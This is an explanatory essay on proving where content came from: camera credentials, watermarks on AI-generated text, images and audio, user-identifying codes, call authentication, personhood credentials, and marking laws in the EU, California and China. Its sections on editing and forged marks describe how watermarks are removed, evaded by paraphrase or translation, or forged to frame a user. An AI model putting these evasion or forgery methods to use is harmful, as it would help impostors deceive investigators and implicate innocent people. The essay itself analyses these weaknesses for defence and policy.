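Nikon added credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera could sign a picture it should have rejected. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure function, which combines several shots into one, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. A user could include an image from a camera without credentials, and the result would still pass the authenticity checks. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA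 Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted that the credentials feature was still officially a test version.

Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The signatures worked as designed, but the camera signed a false record because its software had accepted the wrong input.

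Revocation also casts doubt on the honest photographs that customers had signed in the meantime, since a viewer can't tell them from the fake ones. It works only if the software that checks a picture looks up whether the certificate is still valid, which the camera maker doesn't control. Nikon was lucky that the person who found the flaw published it. A forger who found it first could have kept it secret and used it to put a genuine signature on a fabricated picture.

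### Watermarks in pictures, sound and text

Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no record attached, and many websites discard attached data when they process an upload. A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the content itself. The tool makes tiny changes to many pixels in a picture, or to the sound in a recording. People don't notice them, but a program that knows the pattern can often find it even after somebody compresses or crops the file. Google's version is called SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs among its partners.

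Text has no pixels to adjust, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the method on which many others build:

1. Before the model chooses a word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to draw up a list containing, say, a quarter of the vocabulary. The list is different for almost every word.
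2. The program nudges the model towards words on the list.
3. To check a text, somebody with the key rebuilds each list and counts how many of the words are on it.

Take a text of 200 words. A writer who knows nothing of the lists would choose a listed word about a quarter of the time, so the expected count is 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the count, is the square root of 200 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 6.1. Suppose the check finds 90 listed words. That is 40 more than expected, a score of about 6.5 standard deviations. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

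The usual approximation treats the count as following a bell curve and puts the probability of such a score by chance at about 1 in 30 billion. An exact calculation gives about 1 in 1.5 billion. The difference doesn't matter here, but the approximation exaggerates the strength of the evidence in the extreme cases where people most want to rely on it.

Repeated text can badly mislead a watermark detector. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys and found far more false alarms than the theory predicted. One short, unwatermarked entry about a genus of insects got a score that should occur by chance once in 10²¹ texts, because it repeated the same line-break symbols and each repetition counted as new evidence. When they counted each combination of words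 only once and used exact calculations, the false alarms fell to the predicted rate for nearly all the versions they tested.

The mark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a standard phrase. Watermarking has little effect on output quality, though. The largest model that Fernandez and colleagues tested averaged 32.6% on a set of question-answering, mathematics and programming tests without the watermark and about 32% with it.

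Even a perfect watermark of this kind identifies a tool, not a person. Millions of people use the same chatbot, and the sender may have received the text from somebody else. The mark still shows an investigator which company to ask for records. If several companies share one watermark, the detector must also show which one applied it.

### Watermarks that identify a user

Some researchers want watermarks to identify the customer who requested a text. *PURA* (2026) describes a watermark that can encode who requested the text, when, and from which version of the model. The simplest way to identify the user is to give each user a separate secret key and test a suspicious text against all the keys.

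Testing so many keys makes a false match more likely. Suppose the provider has 100 million users and each test has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, which the text with 90 listed words would just satisfy. The chance that a text with no watermark matches at least one user is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ, where *p* is the error rate of one test and *M* is the number of users. With these figures it is 9.5%, so a user with no connection to the text could become a suspect even though each test has a very low error rate.

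The provider can require a higher score. To cut the overall risk to one in a million, each test would need an error rate of one in 100 trillion, which takes about 101 listed words out of 200 instead of 90. But a stricter threshold misses more real matches. Alternatively, investigators can test only people already suspected on other evidence. With 50 suspects, the risk that any of them matches by chance is about 1 in 20 million, so the code works far better for checking existing suspects than for identifying new ones.

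Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging about 149 tokens. With an overall false alarm rate of one in a million, the better of two methods identified the right user for 59% of texts with 1,000 users and an estimated 55% with 10,000. Nearly all the remaining texts were attributed to nobody, and almost none to the wrong user.

Later methods put a code directly into the words. In *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026), each user has a code of 24 binary digits, enough for about 16.8 million people. A secret codebook stretches it to 127 digits, and the model expresses each digit by favouring one half of its vocabulary or the other. Any two stretched codes differ in at least 35 places, so a detector can misread up to 17 digits and still recover the right code.

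The method recovered 24-digit binary codes almost perfectly from 200 tokens and did well with 127. It was weaker on very short texts from some models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use. Giving each of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users a unique code would take 30 digits. A twenty-word threat is far too short for any of these schemes to work.

### Editing and uploading

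The word-list watermark is fragile because each list depends on the words before it. When the list depends on the four preceding tokens, as in the tracing experiment, changing one token disrupts the watermark at that position and the next four. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random leaves only about 17% of positions intact. With those settings, Fernandez and colleagues detected 76% of untouched texts and 3% of altered ones. Making each list depend on only one preceding token raised detection of altered texts to 30% but made the prose more repetitive.

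Newer schemes cope better with light edits. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered the whole code from 86% of 200-token texts after 10% of the tokens were replaced, compared with 31% for a rival method. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90% accuracy after paraphrasing, for 32 digits in 300 tokens. If that means each digit is right 90% of the time, all 32 would be right only about 3% of the time without error correction. Janas and colleagues found that inserted words and heavy rewriting remain difficult. Someone who asked a second chatbot to reword a threat would get heavy rewriting.

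Platforms are often the weak point in labelling AI-generated pictures and video. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. In an audit published the same month by Indicator, a news site that covers digital deception, platforms labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. These tests are more than a year old, and they measured whether viewers saw a label, so some unlabelled files may still have carried marks.

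Platforms can identify AI-generated content better if they look for marks. Meta has labelled AI content since 2024 and is now testing a tool that checks whether an image came from Meta's own generator (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). A negative result doesn't show that an image wasn't AI-generated, because it may have come from a different generator.

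The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a recording is genuine unless marks survive on nearly all fakes. Suppose a readable mark survives on 30% of fakes and never appears on genuine recordings. A fake is then 0.7 times as likely as a genuine recording to be unmarked, so the missing mark barely changes the odds that the recording is fake. If marks survived on 95% of fakes, the ratio would be 0.05, and a missing mark would be reassuring. People may treat unmarked content as genuine long before marking is that reliable.

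### Forged marks

Determined people can remove watermarks from text, images and sound, and can sometimes add an AI tool's watermark to content the tool didn't make. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev reported that, for less than $50, they could remove or imitate text watermarks that researchers had thought secure, succeeding more than 80% of the time on average. Developers have since designed stronger schemes, but no test can show that a new scheme is safe.

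A forged mark can be a false flag. Somebody could add an AI watermark to a genuine recording to get it dismissed, or imitate the code that identifies a company's customer to blame that customer. They might not need to forge the code, because a person who publishes a long AI-written article would be publishing their own code with it, and an impostor could reuse the passage.

Investigators need to distinguish the chance that a text matches a customer's watermark code by coincidence from the chance that someone forged the code. Suppose the code is readable in 90% of the customer's texts, and an unrelated text matches it once in a billion. The likelihood ratio against coincidence is then 900 million. But if one impostor in a thousand could obtain or imitate the code, the ratio against an impostor is only 900, and a stricter statistical test would not raise it. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking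 For Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes such a code, advises against relying on it as the only evidence when the stakes are high.

Opening the detector to everyone lets forgers test their work against it, but if only the company can use it, nobody else can check an accusation.

### Signed messages from institutions

A government office, bank or newspaper can instead sign what it sends, so that recipients can treat anything unsigned as doubtful. This does not require the impostor's cooperation. Email providers already do this at the level of the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. An organisation can publish a rule for receiving servers to reject mail that falsely uses its domain. If the domain in the Proud Boys emails had had such a rule, and the receiving companies had enforced it, many of those emails might never have arrived. The rule does not block mail from a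 similar-looking domain that the impostor has registered.

A signature helps most when the institution uses it every time. Suppose a sheriff's office signs 99% of its messages and impostors can't sign any. An impostor's message is then 100 times as likely to be unsigned as a message from the office. If the office signs only 10%, the ratio is about 1.1, and a missing signature is almost no evidence of impersonation. A partial rollout can therefore look like progress while giving the public little protection.

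Recipients also need an easy way to check who is contacting them. Since 2023 the British bank Monzo has shown in its app whether its staff are currently on the phone to the customer. A customer who gets a call from someone claiming to be from Monzo can check the app instead of relying on how the caller sounds.

### Authenticated numbers and calling back

Phone companies can sign calls using a system known in the United States as STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network signs the number and adds a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that they have the right to use the number, a B means it knows the customer but not whether they have that right, and a C means it is only passing the call on. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. Large US phone companies have had to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks since 2021,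 but a signature can be lost when a call crosses older equipment.

Lingo Telecom gave its customer's fake Biden calls in New Hampshire an A, this system's highest grade, although they showed a number that belonged to somebody else. This made other companies less likely to recognise the calls as spoofed, and Lingo paid $1 million for the failure. As with Nikon, the signature was only as reliable as the checks behind it. The system still identifies the company that signed, so regulators can fine it for a false A.

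Authentication verifies the number but doesn't identify the speaker. A thief with the daughter's phone could make a correctly signed call to her parents.

Calling back is a simpler and often better way to verify a caller. The recipient hangs up, finds the supposed caller's number in their own records or on an official website, and calls it. An impostor can copy a voice, a face and a displayed number, but usually can't answer a call to the real person's phone. Families can agree on a password for the same purpose.

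Scammers try to keep people from using the callback procedure by insisting on secrecy, as in the $2.85 million case with its non-disclosure agreement, or by claiming that hanging up will get somebody killed. A company can require a second employee to call back before any large payment, so that the person being pressured can't skip the check. If a caller tells a parent that their daughter is in danger, someone else in the house can call her while the parent stays on the line.

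### Proving that someone is human

Some messages come from people who have good reasons not to give a name. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would show that an account belongs to a real person without showing which one:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it.
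2. The applicant's phone stores the credential.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a mathematical demonstration that it holds a valid credential, together with a pseudonym that works only on that website.
4. The website can see whether the same pseudonym has already opened an account. It can't learn the person's name or connect the pseudonym with one used elsewhere.

If a platform required proof that each account belongs to a different person, someone it banned could not return the next day under a new name, and a team of ten would find it hard to run a thousand accounts. This could be more useful than any watermark to a harassment victim who blocks a sender and hears from a new account within an hour. But people could rent out their credentials or let an AI agent use them, and the proof doesn't reveal who is behind an act, so a human impostor would pass.

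Choosing an issuer is the other difficulty. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, issues proofs of humanity after scanning people's irises, and authorities in Spain, Kenya and Hong Kong have ordered it to stop collecting the scans. A government issuer would leave out people without papers. Several issuers would give people more choice but also let each person hold more than one credential.

### Which measures would have stopped an impersonation

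| Impersonation | Marking AI output | Verifying the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Osceola voicemail in an officer's voice | Would help only if the cloning tool marked its audio, the mark survived the phone network and something checked it | Calling the sheriff's office on its published number would have exposed it |
| Boone County kidnapping call | The same, with no time to check | Authentication might have flagged the daughter's number; calling her might have exposed the scam |
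| Fake Biden robocall | Could point to the voice tool after the call | Authentication should have stopped it, but Lingo wrongly graded the calls A |
| Request to the New York firm for $2.85 million | Would not expose a human "lawyer" | Calling the chief executive on a known number would have exposed it |
| Recording of the Pikesville principal | Might have cleared Eiswert sooner | Nothing to verify, because the recording did not pretend to be a message from him |
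| Five imitations of Hui Bo on Bluesky | Would not expose a copied name | A verified account for the real Hui Bo would help; personhood credentials might stop one person from opening five |

Verifying the sender would have been the better defence in most of these cases, and nearly every check in the right-hand column already exists. It would not have helped in Pikesville, where the fake was presented as a secret recording. People don't sign conversations they don't know are being recorded, so the lack of Eiswert's signature proved nothing. Marking is more useful for fakes of that kind, provided that the forger used a tool that marks its output and that later edits, like the background noise added in Pikesville, did not destroy the mark.

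### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union, California and China now require AI companies to mark at least some of what their tools make.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; older systems from 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026, with more duties in 2027 and 2028 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
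| Who must mark it | Providers of generative AI | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Providers of generative AI services |
| Social platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must look for provenance data from 2027 | Must look for hidden labels and tell users |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that machines can detect their output as AI-generated. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). That date has just passed, so there is no record yet of how well companies comply or how strictly regulators will enforce the duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),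 the Commission's AI Office enforces the duty where one company provides both the model and the product built on it.

Most large companies will probably follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting the duty. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code asks for both signed data and a watermark wherever the format allows, on the grounds that no single technique is good enough. Signatories must offer a free detection tool that lets users download a signed copy of the result, which a victim could attach to a complaint. They may limit detectors for watermarked text to vetted users, such as police, journalists and researchers, because these detectors are less reliable. The code encourages but does not require companies to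 record their name and the time of creation, both of which an investigator would want.

The EU has deliberately avoided marks that identify users. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the marking duty focuses on how content was made, "not on who created the content", and companies should not process information about the creator to mark it. The guidelines aren't binding, but they make a watermark containing a customer code legally risky in Europe.

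Several exceptions in the EU's marking and labelling rules cover what harassers and covert campaigns do. Watermarking isn't required for very short text, and the code mentions 200 tokens as the threshold, which would leave out most threats and nearly all social media comments. The guidelines also exempt AI translation and light polishing, so an operator who writes propaganda in Russian and has a chatbot translate it can get English text that legally needs no mark. A separate duty to label deepfakes openly doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A former partner who clones a voice out of spite doesn't have to label the recording, although the tool's provider must still mark it.

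California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, an optional visible label, and a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). It does not cover text. The detection tool may reveal which system made a file but not personal information about the user. Large platforms must check for standard provenance data from January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer buyers an optional mark on new devices from January 2028, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The platforms' duty to check addresses the weakness The Washington Post found, so it may help more than the marking itself.

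China's system is the strongest of the three for attribution. Providers must add a visible or audible label where content might mislead, and a hidden label in the file with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. No one may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Providers must also verify their users' identities, so the reference number may lead to a named person. This also makes the system the most dangerous of the three for a critic of the government.

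Marking laws cannot ensure that an open-weight model's output carries a mark, because the person running the model can switch marking off. The laws will mostly help catch people who use popular tools and take no precautions. They are still useful because many impersonators are careless, and a mark that is free to add can save an investigator weeks of finding out which company to approach.

### The cost to anonymous speakers

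The strongest argument against marks and signatures is that they can expose people who need to hide. A photograph's credential may include the time, the place and the device. Even without a name, a certificate unique to one camera could link all of an anonymous photographer's published pictures. Nikon issued certificates to customers registered with its cloud service, so it could presumably match at least some of them to names. Similarly, if a dissident wrote a pamphlet with a chatbot that puts a code in its output, anyone with the key, or the legal power to demand it, could identify the author. A fraudster can switch to an unmarked tool, but a dissident may not know that the code is there.

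When a bank or a sheriff's office signs its messages, nobody loses any privacy, because an institution has no need to speak anonymously. Cost is almost the only argument against this. But if private people had to sign what they say, a website could refuse to carry anything from those who wouldn't or couldn't get a credential, even if the credential hid their names.

People can also face pressure to sign their content when no law requires it. Suppose a bystander films a police beating and, fearing reprisals, removes the file's attached data before posting the video. If viewers have come to expect credentials, the officers can point to the missing one and call the video a fake, which adds to the liar's dividend. A newsroom can help by examining the original file in private, confirming who filmed it, and publishing a copy with its own signature. Viewers can then rely on the newsroom's reputation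 without learning who the witness is.
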